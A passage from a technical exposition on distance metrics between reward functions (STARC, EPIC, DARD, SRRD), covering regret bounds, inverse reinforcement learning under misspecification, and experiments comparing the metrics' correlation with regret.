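If R1 is not trivial, we divide by its range and get d1 ≤ (U2/L1)·d2. Exchanging d1 and d2 gives d2 ≤ (U1/L2)·d1. If R1 is trivial but R2 is not, we swap R1 and R2, which changes neither distance. If both are trivial, both distances are zero, by the extra condition in the definition of completeness. Each distance is therefore at most a constant multiple of the other, so they are *bilipschitz equivalent*.

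Every STARC metric is sound and complete, and any two distances with both properties are bilipschitz equivalent. Such distances therefore agree on which reward functions are at distance zero. Skalse and colleagues conclude that we should not expect to improve significantly on STARC metrics.

I think this conclusion is too strong. Two equivalent distances can differ by a factor of hundreds and can disagree about which of two reward functions is closer to the true one. The constants depend on the environment, so a threshold that implies low regret in one environment may be uninformative in another. The result does show that a sound and complete distance cannot behave completely differently from a STARC metric, for example by going to zero where the STARC metric does not. But some distances within the family are still better than others.

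One choice has constants that hold in every environment. Divide each canonical reward by its range, and use the range to measure the distance as well:

d(R1, R2) = range( s(R1) − s(R2) ).

This is a STARC metric because the range is a norm on the canonical rewards. The proof of its bounds is short. Take any number λ ≥ 0, and any switch from π1 to π2 that does not lower the return under R2. Subtracting λ·R2 from R1 can only increase the loss, so the loss under R1 is at most range(R1 − λ·R2). Finding the worst switch is a linear programme with one constraint involving R2, and by linear programming duality the bound is exact for the best λ:

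worst-case regret = the smallest value of range(R1 − λ·R2) over all λ ≥ 0.

Now scale R1 and R2 so that both have range 1. Choosing λ = 1 shows that the regret is at most d, so U = 1. For the lower bound, the triangle inequality gives

range(R1 − R2) ≤ range(R1 − λ·R2) + |λ − 1|.

The ranges of R1 and λ·R2 are 1 and λ, so |λ − 1| is also at most range(R1 − λ·R2). So d is at most twice the regret, which gives L = 1/2. If R2 is trivial, the distance and the regret are both 1, so the bounds still hold.

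With this metric, R1 is at distance 0.086 from R4 and 0.0013 from R7, so the two errors are now in the right order. Both constants are the best possible for this metric. R1 and −R1 are at distance 2 with a regret of 1, and R5 and R6, the pair used to test the earlier bound, are at distance 0.2 with a regret of 0.2.

The drawback is that computing each range requires solving two planning problems, so computing one distance requires solving six. This is easy in a small environment, but there we could also compute the worst-case regret directly from the linear programme. In a large environment, it would mean training six agents, and one reason for using a distance was to avoid training any. The L2 versions need less computation only because they ignore how often the agent can visit each transition.

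### Learning from someone whose behaviour we misunderstand

The lower bound matters most when a researcher wants to show that a learning method can go badly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) use a STARC metric for this purpose in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a demonstrator's behaviour. It needs a *behavioural model*, a function f that maps each reward function R to the policy that a demonstrator with that reward function would follow. If a different function g gives the demonstrator's actual policy, the model is misspecified.

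The paper considers three standard models of the demonstrator, who may be optimal, be Boltzmann-rational, or maximise return plus a bonus for acting randomly (maximal causal entropy). The distance is the halved L2 metric with the minimal map, which the thesis later adopts as its standard.

A model f is *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions. First, whenever f(R1) = g(R2), the distance between R1 and R2 is at most ε, so the learner infers a reward close to the true one. Second, the same bound holds whenever f(R1) = f(R2), which covers a demonstrator who follows f. Third, f can produce every policy that g produces. Fourth, f and g differ.

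Soundness makes a positive result under this definition useful, since a reward function within a small ε of the true one is safe to optimise. Negative results are useful because the distance is also complete. Without completeness, a large error in the inferred reward function might be harmless.

#### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate first assume that the behavioural model f gives two reward functions the same policy only when they are at distance zero. The Boltzmann-rational and causal entropy models satisfy this, because their policies determine the reward function up to shaping and S′-redistribution. Such a model is ε-robust to g exactly when g differs from f and g(R) = f(t(R)) for some transformation t that moves no reward function by more than ε. The demonstrator may therefore deviate from the model only by behaving as it predicts for a reward function within ε of the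 true one.

The paper then describes which transformations move no reward function by more than ε. Such a transformation may apply shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling freely, and may make one other change whose L2 size is at most sin(2·arcsin(ε/2)) times the norm of the canonical reward, or about ε times the norm. This expression is correct for the full L2 distance but not for the halved distance the paper defines. For the halved distance it should be sin(2·arcsin ε), about 2ε, as long as ε is below 0.71. The halved distance between R1 and R4 is 0.032, but turning R1 into a reward function that orders policies as R4 does takes a change of at least 6.5% of the canonical norm, which confirms the correction.

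Assuming the wrong temperature parameter β for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is harmless. It is the same as scaling the reward function by a positive number, so the inferred reward function still has the right policy ordering and the distance is zero. The same is true of assuming the wrong weight on randomness in the causal entropy model.

The optimality model is much less robust. Except in environments with one state and two actions, it is not ε-robust to any misspecification when ε is small enough. This is because reward functions with the same optimal policy can be far apart. For example, R1 and (0, 3, 2, 0) share the optimal policy MS but are at distance 0.43. A learner given only MS cannot tell which of the two is correct, even if its model is right.

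#### Small errors in the policy

In practice a learner estimates the demonstrator's policy from a finite sample, so the estimate has some error. Skalse and Abate prove that a model is ε-robust to errors of size δ in the policy if and only if reward functions more than ε apart always give policies more than δ apart. They then prove that if the possible reward functions include all those with some fixed L2 norm, no continuous model meets this condition for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. The Boltzmann-rational and causal entropy models are both continuous.

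A reward function can be large and still give the demonstrator almost no reason to prefer one policy over another. Let N be the shaping reward (−1, −3, 1, 3), and consider N + 0.01·R1 and N − 0.01·R1. They order policies in opposite ways, so they are at the maximum distance of 1. But a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 stays in y with probability 0.504 under the first and 0.4975 under the second. A learner would need to observe about 25,000 choices in y to tell the two rewards apart with reasonable confidence.

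This result depends on allowing demonstrators with arbitrarily weak preferences. If we represent each reward function by its minimal canonical form and assume that this form has a known, fixed length, the possible reward functions form a closed and bounded set. The Boltzmann-rational model is continuous on this set and gives each reward function a different policy, so for every ε some δ meets the condition. Fixing the length is a strong assumption, since it amounts to knowing how much the demonstrator cares about the outcome, but it shows that small errors in the data cause the difficulty only when preferences can be arbitrarily weak.

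#### A slightly wrong discount rate

A model that is invariant to shaping with its own discount rate is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5 if the demonstrator discounts at a different rate. This holds however close the two rates are, provided that in some state the choice of action affects the next state. The same is true of a model that is invariant to S′-redistribution and assumes a slightly wrong transition function. All three standard models have both invariances.

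The two-state example shows how this happens. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 has reward function R1 and discount rate 0.5, but the learner assumes 0.51. The reward function (−0.5, 0, 0, −1.5) explains the behaviour perfectly under the learner's assumption. It also happens to be equivalent to R1 at the true rate, so learning it would do no harm.

However, the learner's model is invariant to shaping at 0.51, so adding any such shaping term explains the behaviour equally well. With Φ(x) = 1000 and Φ(y) = 0, the result is

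(−490.5, −1000, 0, 508.5).

At the true rate of 0.5, most of this term is again shaping, but 0.01 × 1000 = 10 remains as a reward for each step that ends in x. An agent that optimises this reward function goes to x and stays there, which is the worst possible policy under R1. The distance from R1 is 0.94 and the regret is the full range.

The threshold of 0.5 comes from a simpler pair of reward functions, the zero function and a pure shaping term at the learner's discount rate. A demonstrator with either one shows no preference between actions. At any other discount rate, the shaping term can favour some policies over others, and it is then non-trivial. The standard distance between a trivial reward function and a non-trivial one is exactly 0.5.

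The same construction works for the transition function, with R1* in place of the shaped reward. A learner who believes that staying in x never slips to y cannot distinguish R1* from R1, even though the two rewards favour opposite behaviour when slips occur.

These are worst-case results, and they depend on the learner being free to choose extreme reward functions. In the discount example, the error is the difference between the two rates times the size of the potential. With Φ(x) = 10 instead of 1000, the error is only 0.1 per step and MS is still the best policy. A learner that prefers small reward functions would therefore avoid this failure, although it would need some other reason to believe that the true reward function is also small. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of possible reward functions to avoid these results, and note that the restricted set must still contain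 the true one.

How much a distance of 0.5 matters also depends on L. In the two-state example, it guarantees that some switch of policy loses at least 32% of the range. In the environment with the rarely visited state z, the guaranteed loss is only about 0.03%. A proof that the learner can be 0.5 away from the truth is therefore alarming in the first environment, but it would take further argument to show that it is alarming in the second.

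Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is highly sensitive to misspecification, and that anyone using it to discover what people want should examine the learnt reward function carefully. They also suggest using a probabilistic definition of robustness and studying demonstrators who do not discount exponentially. Skalse's thesis continues this work. Chapter 7 covers these robustness questions and adds transfer learning, where the learnt reward function is used in a different environment. Chapter 8 considers restricted sets of reward functions, assumptions about the true reward function and the learner's inductive bias, and a probabilistic form of the analysis.

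## Why do the EPIC and DARD canonicalizations fail these conditions?

The older distances EPIC and DARD are built like a STARC metric, but their canonicalizations don't remove S′-redistribution, which is enough to make both regret bounds fail.

### EPIC borrows its potential from a scrambled environment

The older of the two is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed as a way to compare reward functions without training an agent. It uses one distribution over states and one over actions. Draw states S and S′ independently from the first and an action A from the second. The canonical reward is

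C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γ·R(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γ·R(S,A,S′) ].

Let m(s) be the average reward on transitions out of s, over all actions and all next states, including next states that the agent cannot reach from s. Let M be the average of m over states. The formula becomes

R(s,a,s′) + γ·m(s′) − m(s) − γ·M,

which is R shaped with the potential m(s) + γM/(1−γ).

This potential is the value function of an agent that picks its actions at random in an environment where every action leads to a random state. Starting from s, the agent earns m(s) on the first step and M on average at every later step, so its expected return is m(s) + γM/(1−γ). EPIC is therefore value-adjusted levelling with a value function from this random environment and without the final average over next states. Shaping cancels but S′-redistribution does not, as with any value function from another environment.

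EPIC then compares the canonical rewards by their *Pearson distance*, √((1−ρ)/2), where ρ is their correlation over a chosen *coverage distribution* of transitions. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for perfectly opposed ones. If the coverage distribution draws s, a and s′ independently from the distributions used above, every canonical reward has mean zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that the Pearson distance is then half the weighted L2 distance between the normalised rewards, so after canonicalization EPIC works just like a STARC metric.

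In the two-state example, EPIC's outputs span six dimensions, while those of a canonicalization function span two. The four extra dimensions come from the impossible transitions. With uniform distributions, the distance between R1 and R3 is 0 if the shaping that produced R3 covers all eight transitions. If R3 has the same rewards on the possible transitions but zero on the others, the distance is 0.51. The distance between R1 and R1*, which differ only by the reward of 1000 on an impossible transition, is 0.72.

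### Opposite behaviour at almost no distance

Those distances are too large, but the same example also produces distances that are too small, which are more dangerous. Let P+ and P− both assign reward 1 to the impossible transition (x, stay, y). For staying in y, P+ assigns a small reward ε and P− assigns −ε. Every other reward is zero. On the possible transitions, P+ is ε·R1 and P− is −ε·R1, so they order policies in opposite ways and the worst-case regret is the full range. VAL maps them to opposite outputs, which are as far apart as two normalised rewards can be.

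Under EPIC, m(x) = 1/4 and m(y) = ±ε/4. The table gives each canonical reward in sixteenths, split into the part from the reward of 1 and the part multiplied by ε. The second part is added under P+ and subtracted under P−.

| Transition | Possible? | Part from the 1 | Part multiplied by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x, stay, x) | yes | −3 | −1 |
| (x, stay, y) | no | 11 | 1 |
| (x, move, x) | no | −3 | −1 |
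| (x, move, y) | yes | −5 | 1 |
| (y, stay, x) | no | 1 | −5 |
| (y, stay, y) | yes | −1 | 13 |
| (y, move, x) | yes | 1 | −5 |
| (y, move, y) | no | −1 | −3 |

The squares in the two columns add up to 168 and 232, and the dot product of the columns is −8, so the correlation is

ρ = (168 − 232ε²) / √( (168 + 232ε²)² − (16ε)² ).

At ε = 0.1 this is 0.973, and the EPIC distance is 0.117. At ε = 0.01 the distance is 0.012, and it keeps shrinking in proportion to ε while the regret stays at 1. Soundness would need a constant U of at least 8.6 in the first case and 85 in the second. The required U grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no single U works for every ε.

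Leaving the impossible transitions out of the coverage distribution does not help here, although Gleave and colleagues recommend it in general because it tightens their regret bound. With equal weight on the four possible transitions, the distances are 0.287 and 0.030, which still shrink to zero because the reward of 1 affects m(x), and through it the outputs for possible transitions.

A map is *EPIC-like* if it is linear, changes a reward only by potential shaping, and gives two rewards the same output exactly when they differ by potential shaping. An EPIC-like metric applies such a map, then normalises and measures distance as a STARC metric does. Skalse and colleagues, who define this class, prove that no EPIC-like metric is sound in any environment.

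The proof generalises P+ and P−. Let Z be a non-zero reward that averages to zero over next states, and let R be any non-trivial reward. Every policy earns the same under Z, but Z is never pure shaping, so c(Z) is not zero. The canonicalized outputs of Z + εR and Z − εR are c(Z) + ε·c(R) and c(Z) − ε·c(R). As ε shrinks, both approach c(Z), so the distance between them after normalisation goes to zero, even though the two rewards order policies in opposite ways for every ε > 0.

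The published version of this proof has a gap. It takes R from a subspace with one representative for each S′-redistribution class, and assumes that every non-zero member is non-trivial. The column "part from the 1" in the table is a counterexample. It is non-zero on possible transitions, so it is not an S′-redistribution of zero, but it is trivial because every policy earns −1/4 under it. Choosing a non-trivial R at the start fixes this.

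### Two rewards that agree in every environment

The lower bound fails in any single environment whenever two rewards differ by S′-redistribution, as R1 and R1* do. These two rewards disagree if an attempt to stay in x can end in y, so a defender of EPIC could argue that the distance between them should be positive. Skalse and colleagues give another pair to which this argument does not apply.

Let R8 assign reward 1 to (x, stay, x) and 0.1 to (x, stay, y), and let R9 swap these two values. Both assign 0 to every other transition. If staying in x leaves the agent there with probability p, the average reward for that action is p + 0.1(1−p) under R8 and 0.1p + (1−p) under R9. Both averages are positive for every p, so each reward is a positive multiple of the other after averaging. The two rewards therefore order policies identically for every transition function and start distribution, but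 their EPIC distance is 0.74.

The difference between R9 and R8 is harmless when added to R8 but harmful when added to most other reward functions. This is consistent with the result of Ng, Harada and Russell that only potential shaping is safe in all environments, because their result concerns terms that can be added to *any* reward function.

Gleave and colleagues had already said that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, and argued that no distance can give one in arbitrary environments. In their example, each action leads to a random state, so all policies earn the same if the reward depends only on states. A reward for the action itself, like R1, still separates policies there. The example rules out a lower bound with one constant for all environments, but the constant in a STARC metric's bound only has to hold for its own environment. R8 and R9 show a separate defect, since a distance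 of zero between them would not lead to regret in any environment.

### What EPIC gives in return

EPIC deliberately includes impossible transitions because Gleave and colleagues wanted to know how a learnt reward would perform after deployment, where the dynamics may differ from those in training. Suppose people prefer state A to B and B to C, but the learnt reward ranks A above C above B. An agent trained where it can reach A will go there, as people want. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, the worst state. A distance computed only from the training environment can miss this error.

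Their main theorem bounds the loss from optimising the wrong reward:

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ 16·K·‖R1‖₂·D / (1−γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, π1 is optimal under R1 and π2 under R2. K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the transitions that these two policies make, and for a uniform distribution it is at most |S|²|A|. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to every pair of policies with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1), and to every EPIC-like metric:

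J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U·L2(R1)·D.

The same constant U works for every transition function and start distribution. For EPIC with uniform distributions, following the steps of the proof gives U = 4√(1+γ²)/(1−γ), which does not depend on the number of states. At γ = 1/2, U is about 8.94.

No STARC metric gives this kind of guarantee, because R1 and R1* have distance zero in the original environment but favour opposite behaviour once the stay action slips.

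P+ and P− satisfy the EPIC bound by a wide margin. At ε = 0.1, switching from MS to MM loses 0.15 under P+, and the bound allows 1.05. At ε = 0.01, the loss is 0.015 and the bound is 0.105. The absolute loss shrinks with the distance, but it is still everything the agent could have earned.

Skalse and colleagues argue that the second description is the one that matters, because a loss should be scaled by the range. L2(R1) can be arbitrarily large even when the range is tiny, because it counts rewards that no policy can collect. This argument is convincing for a known environment. The L2 norm of R1* is 1000 times that of R1, so the guarantee for R1* is far weaker, although behaviour has not changed.

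The argument is weaker for an unknown environment, because nobody can compute the range. If attempts to stay in x start to fail one time in ten, P+ and P− both mostly reward staying in x. At ε = 0.01, the worst-case regret between them then falls from 100% to about 20% of the range, so their EPIC distance of 0.012 is much less misleading than in the original environment.

No distance could offer the stronger guarantee in every environment. Compare R1 with R1 + k·R2 for a tiny k, where both rewards depend only on the state and action. Suppose the agent starts in x, where staying leads to y with a small probability δ and moving always returns the agent to x. The best policy under R1 stays in x until the agent lands in y and then stays there, which earns 2δ/(1+δ). Moving forever earns 0 under R1, the worst possible result, but 2k under R1 + k·R2. If δ is smaller than k, the best policy under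 R1 + k·R2 is to move forever, and its regret under R1 is the full range. Such an environment exists for every positive k, so a distance that bounded relative regret with one constant U for all environments would have to keep the two rewards at least 1/U apart however small k became. A guarantee that covers all dynamics at once therefore has to measure regret against the size of the reward.

### DARD uses the dynamics but only partly

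Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, started from a practical complaint about EPIC. A learnt reward model has never seen a robot teleport across a room, so its output for that transition is arbitrary, yet EPIC averages over many such transitions. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws next states from the environment instead:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γ·R(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γ·R(S′,A,S″) ],

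where S′ is a next state from s under A, and S″ is a next state from s′ under A. The Pearson distance follows, as in EPIC.

In the first two expectations every transition is possible. The last one uses transitions from S′ to S″, but S″ is drawn from the successors of s′, so some of these transitions may be impossible. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the error to be small, because S′ and S″ both lie near s and s′.

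In the two-state example, score the possible transition (x, move, y). If A is stay, then S′ is x and S″ is y, so the last term contains the reward for (x, stay, y), which is impossible. (These calculations use a uniform action distribution and one draw of A throughout, as in the definition. Drawing the actions separately changes the numbers.)

The last term is not potential shaping either. Any potential-shaping term F satisfies F(x→x) + F(y→y) = F(x→y) + F(y→x), because each side contains every potential once with each sign. For a reward that pays 1 on (x, stay, y) and nothing else, DARD's last term is −1/4 for x→y and zero for the other three transitions, so the left side is 0 and the right side is −1/4. Skalse and colleagues point out that this happens because the term depends on s and s′ jointly.

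For the same reason, DARD is not a projection. Applying it once to this reward gives −0.25 on (x, move, y), and applying it again gives −0.3125. DARD does not preserve the policy ordering, a question Skalse and colleagues also leave open. Under R2 the policies SS and SM both earn 0, but DARD maps R2 to (−1/4, 1/2, 0, 0) on the possible transitions, which gives SS −0.25 and SM −0.375.

#### The three-state counterexample

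Skalse and colleagues prove that DARD lacks a lower bound with an environment of three states, where both actions take the agent from s1 to s2, from s2 to s3 and from s3 back to s1. They compare two rewards that are zero on every possible transition. On the impossible ones, the first reward is 1 for action a1 and the second is 1 for action a2. Every policy has a return of 0 under both rewards. With γ = 0.9 and uniform weight on all 18 transitions, the DARD distance between them is 0.998, almost the maximum.

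This calculation uses a coverage distribution that includes impossible transitions, as in Skalse and colleagues' definition of DARD. Wulfe and colleagues allow any coverage distribution and, in their experiments, sample it by running a policy in the environment. The counterexample disappears under that sampling. Each state has only one successor, so for a possible transition S′ equals s′ and the last term contains only possible transitions. Both outputs are then zero wherever the distribution has any weight, which leaves no variation to correlate.

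This exception holds only because the ring has no branches. In the two-state example each state has two successors, and rewards on impossible transitions affect the outputs for possible ones. Let R10 give −1 for staying in y, so that it equals −R1 on the possible transitions. On three impossible transitions, let it give −2 for (x, stay, y), −4 for (x, move, x) and 4 for (y, stay, x). R1 and R10 then have the same DARD output on the four possible transitions, (0, 1/4, 1/2, −1/2). The distance between them is therefore 0, but the regret is the full range.

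The table compares the distances for the pairs so far. The EPIC column weights all eight transitions equally, and the DARD column weights the four possible ones equally. The VAL column uses the uniform policy and half the L2 distance, so its maximum is also 1.

| Pair | Worst-case regret (share of range) | EPIC | DARD | VAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R1* | 0 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0 |
| R1 and R3, with R3 zero on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0 |
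| R8 and R9 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0 |
| P+ and P−, ε = 0.1 | 1 | 0.117 | 0.313 | 1 |
| P+ and P−, ε = 0.01 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.033 | 1 |
| R1 and R10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0 | 1 |

#### What remains of DARD's guarantees

Wulfe and colleagues give no regret bound for DARD, and Skalse and colleagues worry that it might have none. Skalse and colleagues also say it is unclear whether two rewards with the same DARD output must differ only by potential shaping. For γ below 1, the rewards must differ only in this way if their outputs agree on all transitions, including impossible ones.

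By linearity it is enough to show that a reward with output zero is pure shaping. The correction terms do not depend on the action a, so such a reward cannot depend on it either. Write it as r(s,s′), and let u(s) be its average over next states from s. Setting the output to zero gives

r(s,s′) = u(s) − γ·u(s′) + γ·E[ r(S′,S″) ].

We can substitute this formula for r on its own right-hand side repeatedly. Each substitution adds a function of s minus γ times the same function of s′, and the remainder gains another factor of γ. In the limit, r(s,s′) = f(s) − γ·f(s′) for some f, which is shaping with the potential −f.

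It follows that DARD is an EPIC-like metric when its coverage distribution includes every transition, so the theorems about that class apply to it. It therefore has the weaker upper bound, scaled by the L2 norm of the reward, and is neither sound nor complete. If the coverage distribution includes only possible transitions, even the weaker bound can fail, as R10 shows.

R10 is contrived, and a trained network may not produce such values. Wulfe and colleagues compared EPIC and DARD in two simulated environments, one where an agent avoids bouncing balls and one where a robot arm (Reacher) reaches for a target. They built a reward that returns random noise on infeasible transitions and is otherwise equivalent to the true reward. Under transitions from a random policy, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.642 in the first environment and 0.529 in the second, while its DARD distance was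 0 in both. In Reacher, a reward model learnt from preferences had a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than one learnt by regression (0.165 against 0.182), although agents trained on the preference model earned 32.8 and those trained on the regression model earned 82.3. DARD ranked the two models in the correct order. It did worse where neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards, because noise in the reward model then dominates the comparison.

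### A newer distance for sparse data

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) considers the case where a researcher has rewards for only a small share of all transitions, which may happen because the data are limited or because the environment forbids most steps. In a 10 × 10 grid with four moves, an agent without random jumps can make at most 400 of the 40,000 conceivable transitions.

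Missing transitions distort EPIC badly, because it divides sums over the few observed rewards by the number expected. In a simulation with eight states and one action, Nyanhongo and colleagues shaped a constant reward at random 1,000 times and recorded EPIC's output for one transition, which should never vary. The output's standard deviation was 0 with every transition sampled, 2.84 with about a third missing, and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

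Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds four more expectation terms to the usual three. Grouped by state, the canonical reward is

R(s,a,s′) + γ·h(s′) − g(s) − a constant.

Here g(s) is the average reward for a step from s, plus γ times the average reward for the step after it, minus γ times the average reward for jumping to the end of that second step from any starting state in the sample. The function h(s′) is defined the same way for s′, except that the jumps start from the sample's next states. The Pearson distance is then computed.

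SRRD's map is linear, and Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that it removes potential shaping. Unlike DARD's, its corrections never depend on s and s′ jointly. If starting states and next states have the same distribution in the sample, and no state is terminal, then g and h coincide and SRRD only shapes the reward, which makes it an EPIC-like map. Otherwise its output can fall outside the class of R. SRRD doesn't remove S′-redistribution in either case, so it never meets the condition of one output per class.

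Nyanhongo and colleagues also state an upper bound on regret, under which the difference in performance goes to zero with the distance. That bound cannot be relative to the range for EPIC, DARD or SRRD, even if only possible transitions count. Suppose that trying to stay in x leads to y one time in ten. Two rewards both give −1 for remaining in x and 9 for slipping to y, which averages to zero. For staying in y, one gives ε and the other gives −ε. In all three methods the corrections depend on s and s′ but not on the action, so the canonicalized reward for slipping from x to y exceeds the one for choosing to move there by 9, whatever ε is. As ε shrinks, both canonicalized rewards approach the same non-constant reward and the distance goes to zero, while the two policy orderings remain opposite.

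To support the claim of resilience, Nyanhongo and colleagues bound the shaping that remains when some transitions are missing, relative to the size of the canonical reward. They assume that almost all transitions that follow the dynamics have been sampled. If B is the largest potential divided by the largest unshaped reward, the bounds are B/3 for SRRD, 2B/3 for DARD and B for EPIC. SRRD's bound is lower than DARD's only because the denominator is the number of terms in the formula times the largest reward, and SRRD has eight terms while DARD has four. The absolute bounds on the remaining shaping are equal for the two methods.

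The experiments are better evidence. On 20 × 20 grids, SRRD needed fewer samples than EPIC or DARD to recognise shaped copies of the same reward. In a second test, a nearest-neighbour classifier used each distance to identify which agent a reward function came from. Across 28 combinations of domain and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. The tests show that SRRD detects shaping well in sparse data, but not whether a small distance means safe behaviour, because neither measures regret.

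Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC metrics out of the comparison because VAL needs a value function, and computing one is close to the policy learning that a direct comparison is supposed to avoid. The extra computation is significant in large environments, although evaluating one fixed policy doesn't require searching for a better one. VAL handles forbidden transitions better, because the 39,600 of them in the grid world do not affect it.

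## How are the distances estimated, and how well do they track regret?

Every STARC metric bounds worst-case regret from both sides, but the bounds are too loose to show which metric tracks regret best on ordinary reward functions. Skalse and colleagues therefore compared over two hundred distances with regret in small random environments, where they could compute each distance exactly. They then estimated one distance by sampling in a simulated robot-arm environment, where exact computation is impossible.

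### The random environments

Each environment has 32 states, 4 actions and a discount rate of 0.95, and the agent is equally likely to start in any state. Skalse and colleagues built the transition function by drawing a standard normal number for every triple (s,a,s′) and replacing every number below 1 with −20. They then converted the 32 numbers for each state and action into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. About one number in six is above 1, so a typical action has about five likely next states, and every other state has a probability of around one in ten billion. Without the cut-off, each action could lead to almost any state, and the agent's choice would hardly matter.

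The procedure generates each reward function by drawing 4,096 independent values from a normal distribution, one per triple. One time in five, it sets every value below 3 to zero, which leaves five or six non-zero values on average. It then sometimes multiplies the reward by a random number up to 10, sometimes adds a constant up to 10, and sometimes applies random potential shaping. These three changes preserve the policy ordering, so a good distance should not be affected by them.

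Two reward functions generated in this way are almost always nearly orthogonal, so a test built only from such pairs would contain only large distances. Skalse and colleagues therefore moved from the first reward function to the second in 16 equal steps and compared the first with the one at each step. They did this for 16 starting pairs in each of 192 environments, for 49,152 comparisons in total. For each comparison, they measured how much return is lost under the first reward function when the agent follows the best policy for the second, as a share of the range. They then did the same in the other direction and averaged the two results.

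Each distance combines a map, a norm for normalisation and a metric. Besides VAL with the uniform policy, EPIC and DARD, the experiment included two maps that remove only potential shaping. *VALPotential* is VAL without the final average over next states,

R(s,a,s′) − V^π(s) + γ·V^π(s′),

and *MinimalPotential* gives the smallest reward function that shaping alone can reach. A sixth option leaves the reward function unchanged. For the norm and the metric, the choices are L1, L2, L∞, and versions of these that weight each transition by its probability. Some distances skip normalisation. MinimalPotential appears with only two of the seven normalisation options, partly because its optimiser did not converge for the L∞ norms, so there are 5 × 42 + 12 = 222 distances. (The paper's figure of 223 includes regret itself.)

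The table shows how strongly each distance correlates with regret, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Map | L2 for both steps | L1 for both steps | Best combination of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |
| VALPotential | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| MinimalPotential | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 |

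### Where VAL gains its advantage

In the L2 column, the four maps that don't remove S′-redistribution all score between 0.778 and 0.782, although they treat shaping quite differently. Removing shaping therefore accounts for the rise from 0.618 to about 0.78, and averaging over next states accounts for the further rise to 0.856.

The choice among those four maps matters little for random rewards because shaping, which they remove in different ways, accounts for only 32 of a reward function's 4,096 dimensions. S′-redistribution accounts for another 128 × 31 = 3,968, which leaves 96 that affect the policy ordering. A map that ignores S′-redistribution therefore compares rewards mostly on dimensions that don't affect the ordering.

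The 16 steps probably explain much of why such a map still reaches a correlation of 0.78. The relevant and irrelevant parts of the reward function change together along each series, so almost any sensible distance grows from one step to the next, and regret tends to grow too. A distance that only counted steps would probably also correlate with regret. The experiment has no such baseline, so it is hard to judge how good a correlation of 0.78 is.

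The comparison between maps does not depend on this baseline, because every map is tested against the same series. VAL scores higher than EPIC for 40 of the 42 combinations of norms and, according to the paper's tables, higher than DARD for 40 as well. The size of the advantage depends on the norms. VAL leads DARD by 0.074 with L2 for both steps, but by only 0.012 when each map uses its best norms. Skalse and colleagues call VAL "noticeably better", while Nyanhongo and colleagues say VAL and VALPotential correlate only marginally more tightly with regret than EPIC and DARD do.

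### Why VALPotential comes first

The distance with the highest correlation with regret, 0.876, applies VALPotential, divides by the plain L1 norm and measures with the L1 norm weighted by transition probability. It is not a STARC metric. VALPotential is an EPIC-like map, so it does not give a sound distance with ordinary norms, and with plain L2 it does no better than DARD.

In the two-state example, VALPotential turns the reward of 1000 on the impossible transition of R1* into 1000.125, which dominates the output. With the plain L2 norm for both steps, R1 and R1* are therefore 1.34 apart, out of a maximum of 2. The weighted norm multiplies this entry by its probability of zero, so the distance becomes 0. In any deterministic environment, VALPotential and VAL give the same distance when both steps use weighted norms, because their outputs agree on the one next state that can occur.

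In the random environments, the match is only approximate. The weighted norm gives almost no weight to the 27 or so unlikely next states of each action, but it still counts reward differences among the five likely ones. Skalse and colleagues suggest that ignoring unlikely transitions may in practice come close to removing S′-redistribution.

The lead of 0.003 over VAL is hard to interpret because the paper gives no error bars. The comparisons come from 3,072 series, and a correlation of 0.87 based on that many independent points would have a standard error of about 0.004.

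Weighting also does not restore the guarantee. The two rewards from earlier give −1 for remaining in x, 9 for slipping to y, and ε or −ε for staying in y. They order policies in opposite ways, yet the VALPotential distance between them goes to zero as ε shrinks. This happens because slipping is possible in their environment, so the weighted norm still includes the 9. Random rewards are very unlikely to produce such a pair, so a test of average correlation cannot detect the problem.

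### Choosing the norms

VAL's output is the same for every next state and the transition probabilities sum to 1, so weighting the L1 or L2 norm by those probabilities only changes it by a constant factor. The 36 normalised versions of VAL therefore give 16 different distances. Skalse and colleagues note that eight of the ten best distances use VAL, but those eight are two distinct distances, each appearing four times. The table gives all 16, with the norm used for normalisation on the left and the metric along the top.

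| Normalised by | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Weighted L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.873 | 0.870 | 0.749 | 0.741 |
| L2 | 0.804 | 0.856 | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| L∞ | 0.708 | 0.723 | 0.756 | 0.707 |
| Weighted L∞ | 0.707 | 0.766 | 0.816 | 0.734 |

All 16 distances are STARC metrics and therefore sound and complete, yet their correlations with regret range from 0.707 to 0.873. The theorems rule out some bad distances but do not help to choose among these. Normalising by L∞ probably does worse because a single large advantage sets the scale for the whole reward function, while the L1 norm takes all 128 state–action pairs into account.

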